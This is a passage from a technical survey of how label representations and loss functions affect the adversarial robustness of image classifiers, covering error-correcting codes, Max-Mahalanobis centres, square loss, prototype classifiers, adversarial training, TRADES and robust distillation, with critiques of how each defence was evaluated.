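The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ, which is four for every pair here. If the network gets one bit wrong on a picture of a cat, its output is one bit from "cat" and at least three from every other class, so "cat" is still the nearest codeword. Two wrong bits can cause a tie. If bits 1 and 2 are wrong, the output is two bits from both "cat" and "dog". One-hot vectors differ in only two positions, so a single wrong bit is enough to cause a tie.

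In 2019, Verma and Swami proposed such codes as a defence against adversarial attacks. Their best version used a 16-bit Hadamard code, in which any two codewords differ in eight positions, so the code tolerates any three wrong bits.

They also replaced softmax. The network squeezes each output $z_i$ into the range from −1 to 1 with a function $\sigma$, and the probability of class $k$ depends on how well the result matches its codeword $C_k$:

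$$p_k = \frac{\max(\sigma(z)\cdot C_k,\,0)}{\sum_j \max(\sigma(z)\cdot C_j,\,0)} .$$

In the seven-bit example, a perfect "cat" output scores 7 against its own codeword and −1 against each of the others, so the probability of "cat" is 1. If bit 1 is wrong, cat scores 5, dog and truck score 1 each, and car scores −3, so the probability falls to 5/7, or 0.71. Softmax gives middling probabilities only in a narrow band where the top logits are nearly equal. Under the new rule, confidence declines gradually, and Verma and Swami hoped that attacked pictures would fall in the wide region of low confidence.

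The Hamming argument is weak because it treats wrong bits as if random noise had caused them. Suppose each of 16 bits is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, four or more bits are wrong on about 7% of pictures. If the bits always fail together, the code fails on 10% of pictures, as often as a single bit. An attacker can make them fail together. When all the bits depend on the same features, a perturbation that makes a cat's features resemble a dog's changes all eight bits in which the two codewords differ.

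Verma and Swami therefore divided the bits among several networks, with four bits per network in their best version. Training the networks separately makes their errors less correlated. But perturbations often transfer between networks, and an attacker who has all the weights can follow one gradient through all of them at once.

The original results looked strong, with 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues suspected masking because the reported accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture grey. The code explained why. Each network ended in a sigmoid (a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1), the program took the logarithm of the result and passed it to a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. That chain of operations is numerically very unstable.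 Their attack went as follows:

1. Remove the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replace cross-entropy with the logit difference. Accuracy fell below 20%.
2. Aim at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each.
3. Count the picture as broken if any step of any run fools the classifier, even if the last step does not. Accuracy fell below 5%.

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, attacked the codes differently. They gave every bit its own network, which should make the errors as independent as possible. They noticed that this independence also helps an attacker, who can change one bit and leave the others almost unchanged. Their attack picks a target class, finds the bit furthest from agreeing with the target's codeword, pushes it towards agreement, and repeats, while keeping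 the perturbation's L2 norm small.

The table shows how often targeted attacks succeeded at their strongest settings. The last column compares the typical size of the perturbations as a ratio of root-mean-square changes.

| Dataset | Codes, adapted Carlini–Wagner attack (%) | Codes, new attack (%) | One-hot labels, Carlini–Wagner attack (%) | Perturbation size, codes (new attack) relative to one-hot |
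|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 98.6 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Traffic signs | 42.3 | 93.3 | 81.5 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | 57.6 | 72.3 | 78.0 | 1.4 |

The codes make targeted attacks somewhat harder, but on CIFAR-10 the perturbation only has to be about 20% larger. Part of that gain may come from using many networks instead of one. The attacks also cannot be detected by looking for low confidence. When Zhang and colleagues modified the attack to push each bit further, the wrong class received probabilities similar to those of ordinary pictures.

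*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested an attack that does not need the defence's weights. The attacker had the training pictures and could query the defence for their labels. It trained a substitute network on these labels, perturbed pictures to fool the substitute, and submitted them to the defence. On both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, error-correcting codes were among the seven of nine defences that improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network.

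Other researchers have tried to improve the codes. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports up to 17.4 points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's method, with 22.2% more parameters. That comparison means little now that better attacks have reduced the accuracy of Verma and Swami's method to below 5%. The paper also reports that combining its method with adversarial training gains about 18 points over adversarial training alone. This result is more interesting, but it needs to be tested with an attack designed for the combination. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) learns the codewords instead of taking them from a standard code.

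### Random codewords and squared error

Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, gave each class a random vector of 128 numbers between −1 and 1 and trained a network to match it with squared error. Vectors of 64, 256 and 1,024 numbers gave similar results. This suggests that the distance between codewords is not what matters for robustness, because longer codes should then be more robust.

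They also trained a network on one-hot labels with squared error, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the codewords. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 0.1, or about 25/255.

| Training | No attack (%) | One step (%) | 40 steps of 0.01 (%) | 10 steps of 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, cross-entropy | 93.3 | 19.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| One-hot, squared error | 93.1 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 24.0 |
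| Random codewords, squared error | 93.0 | 60.4 | 83.9 | 39.0 |

Most of the apparent gain comes from the loss. The table also shows clear signs of gradient masking. An attack with 40 small steps did much worse against the codewords than an attack with a single large step, and one with ten larger steps did better than either. The label-smoothed network showed the same pattern.

Saito and Roy then adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to compare distances to the codewords. Its targeted success rate rose from 36.2% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 77.2% on MNIST. They take the remaining failures as evidence of robustness, since the same attack always succeeded against one-hot cross-entropy. But the attack has no fixed budget, so a suitable perturbation always exists, and a failure shows only that the search did not find one. The success rates also do not show how large the successful perturbations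 were.

Their other argument is that squared error reduced the upper bounds on how much convolutional layers can stretch a change in their input, by a factor of up to three. Smaller bounds would improve robustness only if the distances between the network's outputs for different classes did not shrink as much. Training with cross-entropy pushes logits to keep growing, so it may increase both the stretching factors and the distances between outputs.

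### Max-Mahalanobis centres

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to pack the features of each class tightly together, so that each training example would have many neighbours of its own class in feature space. They did this because earlier work had suggested that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones, and collecting more images is expensive.

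They argue that cross-entropy instead scatters the features. Softmax depends only on differences between logits. If one rival class dominates, all the features with a given loss lie roughly on a flat surface, and the loss does not keep them close together on it. Lowering the loss moves the features further from the boundary but does not concentrate them around a point.

In their analysis, the problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. The relevant surface depends on both the true class and the strongest competing class, so with $K$ classes the training set divides into about $K^2$ groups. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, so it has an average of fewer than two images per group, compared with about 1,300 per class.

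The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss removes softmax from training and pulls each feature vector $g(x)$ towards a fixed centre for its class:

$$L = \tfrac12 \|g(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2 .$$

All the centres have the same length, set to 10 in the main experiments. Their directions make the largest inner product between any two centres as small as possible, which spreads them out as evenly as the space allows. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes and enough dimensions, the angle between any two centres is 96.4 degrees and the distance between them is

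$$10\sqrt{\frac{2\times 10}{9}} \approx 14.9 .$$

A low loss now means that a feature vector is inside a small ball around its centre, so the density of training features rises as the loss falls. Dense features still do not guarantee large pixel margins. Cross-entropy may also scatter features less than the argument suggests. Hu and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Papyan and colleagues that, late in cross-entropy training, the features of each class collapse towards a single point, and these points have the same evenly spread arrangement.

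Pang and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-10 against 50-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. They compared it with a version that used the same centres but kept softmax, and with another that placed the centres at random.

| Training | No attack (%) | Untargeted PGD (%) | Targeted PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.6 | 1 or less |
| Even centres with softmax | 92.4 | 9.7 | 1 or less |
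| Random centres, squared distance | 92.3 | 18.4 | 20.9 |
| Even centres, squared distance | 92.7 | 24.8 | 26.6 |

Using squared distance contributed more to these figures than carefully placing the centres did. Training took little extra time, and clean accuracy barely changed.

Tramèr and colleagues brought the accuracy down from 24% to under 0.5% at 0.031. Dividing the logits by a large constant, which had broken defensive distillation, reduced it only to 18%. The attack that worked moved the features towards each wrong centre in turn by minimising

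$$\|g(x)-\mu_i\|_2^2 .$$

This is so much more effective than attacking cross-entropy because the centres are far apart. The squared distance between two centres is about 222. If the classifier uses negative squared distances as logits, an image exactly at its class's centre has a logit of 0 for the true class and about −222 for every other class. Tramèr and colleagues observed values near 0 and −200. With a gap this large, the cross-entropy gradient underflows, as it did for the Atzmon defence, even though the features may be easy to move.

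An attack that increases the distance from the true centre avoids softmax but has two other problems. Training has made that distance almost zero, so its gradient in feature space is tiny and its direction is more or less random. The distance can also grow without causing an error. For example, if the features move from $\mu_y$ to $2\mu_y$, the loss rises from 0 to 50, but the true centre is still the nearest.

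An attack that lowers the distance to a chosen wrong centre has neither problem. At the start, its gradient in feature space has a length of about 30 and points straight at the wrong centre. The prediction changes once the features are closer to that centre than to any other. The attack optimises the same distances that the classifier compares, so it does not depend on how the program turns them into probabilities.

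Pang and colleagues did attack the new loss, although Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper contained no analysis of adaptive attacks. The targeted version of Pang's attack used the same distance to a wrong centre and left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. Trying all nine wrong classes probably explains much of the difference. If an attack on any one target failed on 26.6% of pictures, and the failures were independent, all nine would fail on less than 0.001%. Real failures are correlated, which reduces the benefit of trying more targets, but an attacker still has a much better chance with nine than with one.

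The original paper also used a black-box attack to check for masking. The attack estimated gradients from the model's outputs. As it used more samples, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, approaching the accuracy under PGD. Pang and colleagues concluded that the robustness was real. The agreement between the two attacks was weak evidence, because estimating a gradient more accurately doesn't help an attack if the gradient itself is a poor guide.

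### Square loss with simplex coding

Hu and colleagues use nearly the same targets but describe them as label codes. Simplex coding assigns the $K$ classes evenly spread unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$, and the network is trained with squared error to output the vector for the correct class. For two classes, the codes are +1 and −1. One-hot targets also work with squared error, but do poorly with many classes unless the loss is rescaled.

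A network trained this way can still provide probabilities. For an output $f(x)$, the estimated probability of class $k$ is

$$\frac{(K-1)\,f(x)\cdot v_k + 1}{K}.$$

An output exactly at $v_k$ gives class $k$ a probability of 1 and every other class a probability of 0. Other outputs can give values below 0 or above 1, because the network's output is not constrained to lie between the codes.

Hu and colleagues changed only the loss and its targets, apart from choosing between two settings of learning rate and batch size. At a budget of 2/255, square loss did better in every comparison, but its advantage was much smaller under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD.

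| Dataset and network | PGD, cross-entropy (%) | PGD, square loss (%) | AutoAttack, cross-entropy (%) | AutoAttack, square loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.81 | 30.53 | 2.74 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-10 | 1.04 | 37.47 | 0.33 | 5.37 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 2.31 | 13.76 | 0.99 | 3.67 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-16-10 | 0.83 | 6.48 | 0.42 | 2.73 |

For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the gain is 36 points under PGD but only five under AutoAttack. With either loss, accuracy under AutoAttack is at most 0.16% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. Hu and colleagues describe the square-loss classifiers as "far away from adversarially robust".

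The remaining gains of 1.4 to 5 points are larger than the variation between training runs, so square loss may enlarge the margins slightly. But AutoAttack does not target the label codes. The attack that broke the Max-Mahalanobis centres would be easy to run here and might remove the remaining gains.

Hu and colleagues noticed that an attack can raise the square loss by scaling up the output without changing the class, so they tried attacking the angle between the output and its code. This rarely beat ordinary PGD on cross-entropy. They suggest that the difficulty of attacking square loss directly could help defenders, but an attacker can choose another loss.

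Their theory gives a more direct reason to expect larger margins. It covers very wide networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay close to their starting values, and two classes separated by a gap. With high probability, training with square loss leaves the decision boundary at least a fixed distance from both classes, however many examples there are. The theorem gives no value for this distance, so it is compatible with the tiny margins of real networks.

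Square loss also improved adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With seven attack steps during training, ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 41.88% to 44.76%, and clean accuracy stayed about the same. The square-loss model was trained against the angle attack, so the loss may not account for the whole gain.

The case for square loss is stronger on clean images. Accuracy on them was up to 1.8 points higher for the WideResNets and up to 0.9 points lower for the ResNets. Calibration error fell from 2.8 to 1.0 percentage points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.4 to 6.8 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

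### Speech, noise and word embeddings as labels

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, used much larger targets. Children learn what a dog is by hearing the word, so the team trained networks to output the spoken class name as a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing how loud each pitch is at each moment. They made each target from a single recording of a speech program pronouncing the name, using a grid of 64 by 64 values for CIFAR pictures. The network predicted the class whose spectrogram was closest to its output.

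To find out whether speech itself mattered, they tried several other labels:

- Shuffled speech cuts the spectrogram into 64 slices and rearranges them, which destroys the word but keeps the same numbers.
- Gaussian compositions are pictures of ten overlapping blobs in random positions.
- Random matrices contain independent random numbers. A shorter random vector tests whether the size of the label matters.
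- Constant matrices repeat one number 4,096 times, with a different number for each class.
- Word embeddings are vectors that language models use to represent words, taken here from BERT and GloVe.

Every label type except constant matrices gave about the same accuracy as ordinary labels in the main comparison, which covered speech, shuffled speech and Gaussian compositions. Under attack, networks trained on those three label types did consistently better than those trained on one-hot labels, on both CIFAR datasets and with three network designs. Random matrices did similarly well, so the meaning of the sound seems irrelevant. Constant matrices did worst among the large labels.

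Chen and colleagues propose that the important property of a label is its entropy, which measures how varied the numbers inside it are. A one-hot label for ten classes contains one 1 and nine 0s, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. A constant matrix has an entropy of 0, and a matrix of 4,096 different values has the maximum for its size, $\log_2 4{,}096 = 12$ bits. Gaussian compositions reach that maximum, while speech has 11.35 bits, BERT embeddings 11.17 and GloVe embeddings 5.64. The team hypothesizes that large, varied labels give the network a richer error signal.

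Entropy defined this way is unlikely to be the cause by itself. Adding the same random matrix to every constant label would raise each one's entropy to about 12 bits without changing the distance between any two labels. A network that can add a constant to each output would learn either set of labels equally easily.

Another disadvantage of constant matrices is that they place all the classes on a line, like numbering them from 1 to $K$, whereas random and speech labels spread the classes in many directions. The label values cover a range of 80, so with 100 classes, neighbouring labels differ by only about 0.8 in each value. This could explain the poor results of constant matrices. On CIFAR-100, networks trained on them classified only 19% to 34% of clean pictures correctly when choosing the nearest label, compared with 68% to 71% for ordinary labels.

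The networks also differed in their loss, since the one-hot networks were trained with cross-entropy and the others with the Huber loss, which is squared error for small differences and grows linearly for large ones. Chen and colleagues argue that the loss cannot be responsible for the difference in robustness, partly because label smoothing also appeared to improve robustness while keeping cross-entropy. That argument is weak, since stronger attacks removed the apparent benefit of smoothing. Networks trained on short random vectors were about as robust as those trained on large matrices, which makes the choice of loss a plausible explanation. Training on one-hot labels with the Huber loss would separate the effect of the loss from that of the targets.

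The attacks were too weak to show whether any of the gain was real. Chen and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method and a five-step attack. Each of the five steps was a fifth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the limit of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. Neither attack used random starts. The team measured budgets on rescaled images, and the largest, 0.3, corresponds to about 15/255 on the usual scale.

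For the large labels, the untargeted attack increased the distance from the correct label, and the targeted attack reduced the distance to one random wrong label. Such tests can greatly overestimate robustness. In the Max-Mahalanobis results, accuracy was 48.7% after ten steps of the targeted attack, 26.6% after 50 steps, and under 0.5% when every wrong class was attacked. Dense labels also need to be tested against every wrong class, with more steps and several starts, before their robustness can be considered established.

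The more varied large labels may still be useful when training data is scarce. When Chen and colleagues trained on 20% or less of CIFAR-10, these labels gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary labels with two of the three network designs and similar accuracy with the third.

### Prototypes with a limit on stretching

The methods above place their targets far apart but do not limit how much the earlier layers can amplify a small change in the input. Khan and colleagues (2026) try to control both the spacing and the amplification with prototype classifiers. Each prototype, or learned example of a class, starts as a training image. Training changes its pixels, but it remains an image that a person can view. The network converts the prototype into features to compare it with the input.

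The argument for robustness takes two steps. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of a picture, $w^+$ the nearest prototype of the right class and $w^-$ the nearest prototype of any other class. The prediction cannot change while the features move by less than

$$\frac12\big(\|\phi(x)-\phi(w^-)\|_2 - \|\phi(x)-\phi(w^+)\|_2\big).$$

If the network also stretches changes around $x$ by a factor of at most $L$, dividing this distance by $L$ gives a safe distance in pixel space. For example, if the two distances are 5 and 1, the features can move by up to 2. With $L = 4$, no perturbation of L2 length below 0.5 can change the answer.

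To encourage a small $L$, Khan and colleagues add random noise to each training picture and penalise the network if the features move by more than $L$ times the length of the noise. They set $L$ to 0.032. This takes much less computation than adversarial training because it needs only one extra pass through the network and no search for an adversarial perturbation.

Random noise typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any one direction of a CIFAR image. A network's stretch could therefore average 0.032 over random neighbours and still be about 1.8 in the direction an attacker would choose.

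Even in the random test, the trained networks exceeded the limit on 25% of sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10, where the average stretch was 0.081. Raising the penalty weight from 10 to 100 reduced violations on CIFAR-10 to 40% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 67.0%. On Imagenette, the same increase lowered clean accuracy from 66.5% to 30.7%.

The penalty helped most on MNIST, where it raised the average L2 perturbation needed to change a prototype classifier's answer from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.194 with and without the penalty, and on Imagenette it rose only from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within the variation between runs. The penalty did improve the prototype classifier's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, but each attack used only one random start, so part of that gain may be gradient masking.

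In an early experiment, Khan and colleagues accidentally included the stretching penalty in the loss they attacked. The penalty weakened the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was. They corrected the mistake and warn others about it.

Prototype classifiers can have proven robustness guarantees when they use a suitable distance. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Voráček and Hein with 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The certificate limits perturbations by their LPIPS distance, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look to people, so the result is not comparable with accuracy at 8/255.

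Even without the penalty, prototypes appeared more robust than an ordinary final layer on the same features. On MNIST, the average perturbation needed was 1.57 with prototypes and 0.91 with the ordinary layer. This is surprising because Khan and colleagues used one prototype per class, so choosing the nearest prototype is a linear rule. An ordinary final layer with weights $2\phi(w_k)$ and constants $-\|\phi(w_k)\|_2^2$ makes exactly the same decisions.

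The prototypes may have put the boundaries in better places, or their loss may have been harder to attack. Converting the prototypes into the equivalent final layer and attacking its logit differences would help to distinguish these explanations. Khan and colleagues did a similar conversion for a support vector machine in the same study so that the usual gradient attacks would apply to it.

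## Training on attacked inputs and the labels it uses

Adversarial training keeps cross-entropy and one-hot labels but replaces each training image with an attacked version. Most of the robust accuracy that has held up under strong attacks at 8/255 comes from this change. The labels still matter because an attacked image keeps its original one-hot label even if the attack has removed some of the evidence for that label.

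### The min-max problem and one training step

Where standard training minimises the average loss on unmodified pictures, adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss small on the worst version of each picture within the budget. Wei, Guo and Wang, in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, write the problem as

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \leq \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, c_i).$$

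The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of pictures and their one-hot labels.
2. Move each picture to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
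3. Take seven PGD steps that raise the cross-entropy, with the weights held fixed.
4. Compute the cross-entropy of the attacked pictures against the original labels.
5. Take one gradient step on the weights to lower it, with the perturbations held fixed.
6. Throw the perturbations away. When the same pictures come up again the weights have changed, so the attack starts afresh.

The attack requires seven gradient computations and the weight update requires one, so each training step takes about eight times as much computation as a standard one. Shorter attacks reduce this factor. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) focuses on four robust ImageNet classifiers trained on three-step PGD at 4/255, for which the factor is about four.

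Reducing the attack to a single step is risky because test accuracy under attack can collapse to nearly zero partway through training, an effect called catastrophic overfitting. The network has probably learned to produce gradients that are misleading for the one-step attack, which is an unintended form of gradient masking.

### What TRADES trades

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, put several training methods into one formula. With $x'$ for the attacked picture, the loss is

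$$L(x) + \beta\,\big(L(x') - L(x)\big).$$

Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives standard training and setting it to 1 gives PGD training. At $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is the average of the clean and attacked losses.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the difference in brackets with a measure of how far the attack moves the network's own prediction:

$$-\log p_c(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j(x)\log\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x+\delta)} .$$

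The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. It is therefore at its minimum at the unmodified picture, where its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly different point.

Take two networks and a picture of a cat, with the classes cat, dog and truck.

| | Network A | Network B |
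|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Prediction under attack | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Loss in PGD training | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| TRADES loss, $\beta = 1$ | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| TRADES loss, $\beta = 6$ | 1.61 | 0.92 |

Network A is more confident on the clean picture but misclassifies the attacked one, while Network B has low confidence but never changes its answer. PGD training gives them the same loss because both assign "cat" a probability of 0.4 under attack. TRADES gives A the lower loss when $\beta$ is below about 2.7 and B the lower loss when it is above, so the weight $\beta$ sets how much clean accuracy to give up for a stable answer.

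The one-hot label appears only in the first term of the TRADES loss. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) point out in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* that TRADES uses the network's own prediction as a soft label for the attacked picture.

Another trade-off is between norms. Training a network against L-infinity attacks usually makes it weaker against L2 attacks, and vice versa. Wang, Mo and colleagues try to reduce both trade-offs by training separate copies of a network, for example one on clean images and one on attacked images, and periodically averaging their weights.

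### The best robust accuracy so far

Bunzel surveyed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026. The top model in each ranking is an adversarially trained network with MeanSparse, a step that Amini and colleagues add after training to suppress small variations in the network's features.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Best clean accuracy without adversarial training (%) |
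|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 197 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so better networks may exist outside it. The 73.71% quoted earlier for CIFAR-10 is for the same WideResNet-94-16 without MeanSparse, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranks that version first. AutoAttack is not adapted to MeanSparse, so the 1.6 points that MeanSparse adds are less certain than the rest of the accuracy.

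Some of the clean-accuracy gap in the table comes from comparing networks of different designs. Where Bunzel could find a network of exactly the same design with standard training, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Larger models and more data explain much of the progress. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports 84.33% clean accuracy and 55.19% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES and no extra or generated data. The CIFAR-10 leader is ten times as large and also trained on images made by a generative model. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data.

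RobustBench does not record training compute, but the team that trained the WideResNet-94-16 has estimated how compute affects robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) fits curves that predict this accuracy from model size, amount of data and the quality of the synthetic pictures. The predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching human performance, which is also about 90% on attacked pictures, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs current in 2024.

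### When the label claims too much

People score below 100% on attacked pictures because some of the pictures no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that this is true of about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. A perturbation of 8/255 that fools a robust network may have to weaken real evidence, for instance by blurring the edge of an ear. Even if a careful observer would now say 70% cat and 30% dog, the one-hot label still assigns 100% to cat.

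A large network can meet that demand by memorising the picture. In standard training, networks that memorise label errors are already less robust, and adversarial training produces new doubtful labels at every step, even on a perfectly labelled dataset. Dong, Liu and Shang argued in 2022 that this label noise helps cause robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks and then falls while accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising.

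Wei and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, a small standard network, on attacked CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes through the data. Robust test accuracy peaked at 47.8% on pass 108 and fell to 42.5% by the end. Standard training under the same settings shows no comparable late fall in clean accuracy. The fall in robust accuracy is also much smaller when training perturbations are limited to 2/255, as expected if small perturbations leave most of the evidence for the label in place.

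### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues explain more specifically what the network loses. They distinguish cross-class features, which several classes share, from class-specific features, which belong to only one class. Wheels, for example, are a cross-class feature of cars and trucks. They separate these two classes from the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, but not from each other.

Early in training, the loss is high, and both shared and class-specific features lower it. Later, shared features hinder training because they also raise the logits of wrong classes. Wheels on a car, for example, raise the truck logit too. Training with a one-hot label always pushes that logit lower, so it keeps weakening the link between wheels and "truck". Pictures of trucks weaken the link between wheels and "car" in the same way. The network then relies on features unique to each class, so an attacker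 has fewer features to remove.

To measure this, the team looks at the last layer, where the logit of class $i$ is a sum over features. Feature $j$ contributes $g_j(x)\,W_{ij}$, its activity times its weight. The contributions to a class's own logit, averaged over attacked test pictures of that class, form a vector $A_i$. The similarity of two classes is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the class attribution similarity (CAS) adds up the positive values:

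$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2}, \qquad \mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j}\max(C_{ij},0).$$

With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so CAS can be at most 90.

| Training budget | CAS at pass 10 | CAS at best | CAS at end | Robust accuracy at best (%) | Robust accuracy at end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
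| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

CAS rises and falls with robust accuracy. The same drop from the best point in training to the end appears on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with L2 training and with a small vision transformer. When one-step training collapses, CAS falls to 2.1. Maps of which pixels the network uses show a similar pattern in individual pictures. In one attacked picture of a car, the network at its best point responds to the whole car, including the wheels, while the final network responds only to the curved roof and misclassifies the picture.

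Wei and colleagues also use the table to explain why robust overfitting eases at very large budgets. They argue that this happens because the network learns fewer shared features and so has fewer to forget. The fall in accuracy shrinks from 5.3 to 4.6 to 3.2 points, but it hardly changes as a share of the best accuracy, at 11%, 12% and 10%.

Their theory is less convincing than their measurements. It has three classes, each with a feature of its own, and one shared feature for every pair of classes. Features that are present have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the rest are zero. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to a class's own feature and $w_2$ to its two shared ones. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ picks the rival that is easier to reach, which is the one where the relevant shared feature happens to be weaker. Averaged over pictures, the lead of the true logit under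 attack is

$$w_1(\mu - 2\epsilon) + w_2\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} - 2\epsilon\Big).$$

The term $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ is how far, on average, the smaller of two normal values falls below their mean. Training therefore sets $w_2$ to zero once $\epsilon$ exceeds $(\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi})/2$, but keeps $w_1$ positive up to $\mu/2$. This is the paper's first theorem. The second is that raising $w_2$ towards $w_1$ always makes the true class more likely to win under attack, which would mean that training loses something useful by setting $w_2$ to zero.

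But the formula in the second theorem compares the true class with one rival at a time, while robust accuracy requires beating both rivals. When $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, training drops the shared features. Using them with equal weight would raise the chance of beating a given rival from 66% to 71%, but it would lower the chance of beating both from 66% to about 57%. The toy classifier therefore has higher robust accuracy without them at this budget.

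So the case for cross-class features rests on experiments that show only correlations. Memorising training images could lower both CAS and robust accuracy without one causing the other. Training on one-hot labels with a penalty that keeps CAS high would test directly whether CAS affects robust accuracy.

### Softer labels inside adversarial training

In knowledge distillation, a second network, the teacher, supplies part of the label. For an attacked picture, Wei and colleagues describe a loss that gives weight $1-\lambda$ to the one-hot label and weight $\lambda$ to matching the teacher's prediction. Leaving out temperature, this amounts to cross-entropy with the target

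$$(1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\, p^{\text{teacher}}(x+\delta).$$

If the teacher gives an attacked car 0.70 for car, 0.25 for truck and 0.05 for everything else, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the target for truck is 0.125. The gradient on the truck logit is $p_{\text{truck}} - 0.125$, so training stops lowering the truck probability once it reaches 12.5%, and wheel features can keep some of their weight on the truck logit. In the distilled network, CAS and robust accuracy were each nearly the same at the end of training as at the best checkpoint.

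Uniform label smoothing has a milder version of this effect. In the three-class theory, it rewards any positive logit on a wrong class. Shared features produce those logits, so training keeps these features up to a larger attack budget. Unlike uniform smoothing, a teacher model can give labels that reflect how similar the classes are, such as a higher probability for "truck" than for "frog" on an image of a car.

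Robust distillation began as a way to make small networks robust by copying large ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, list the main versions, which differ mostly in what the teacher sees:

- ARD, the original method of Goldblum and colleagues, guides the student with a robust teacher's prediction on the clean picture.
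- RSLAD uses that clean prediction as the label for both the clean and the attacked picture.
- MTARD has two teachers, one accurate on clean pictures and one robust.
- AdaAD also uses the teacher's predictions on attacked pictures while it searches for the perturbation.

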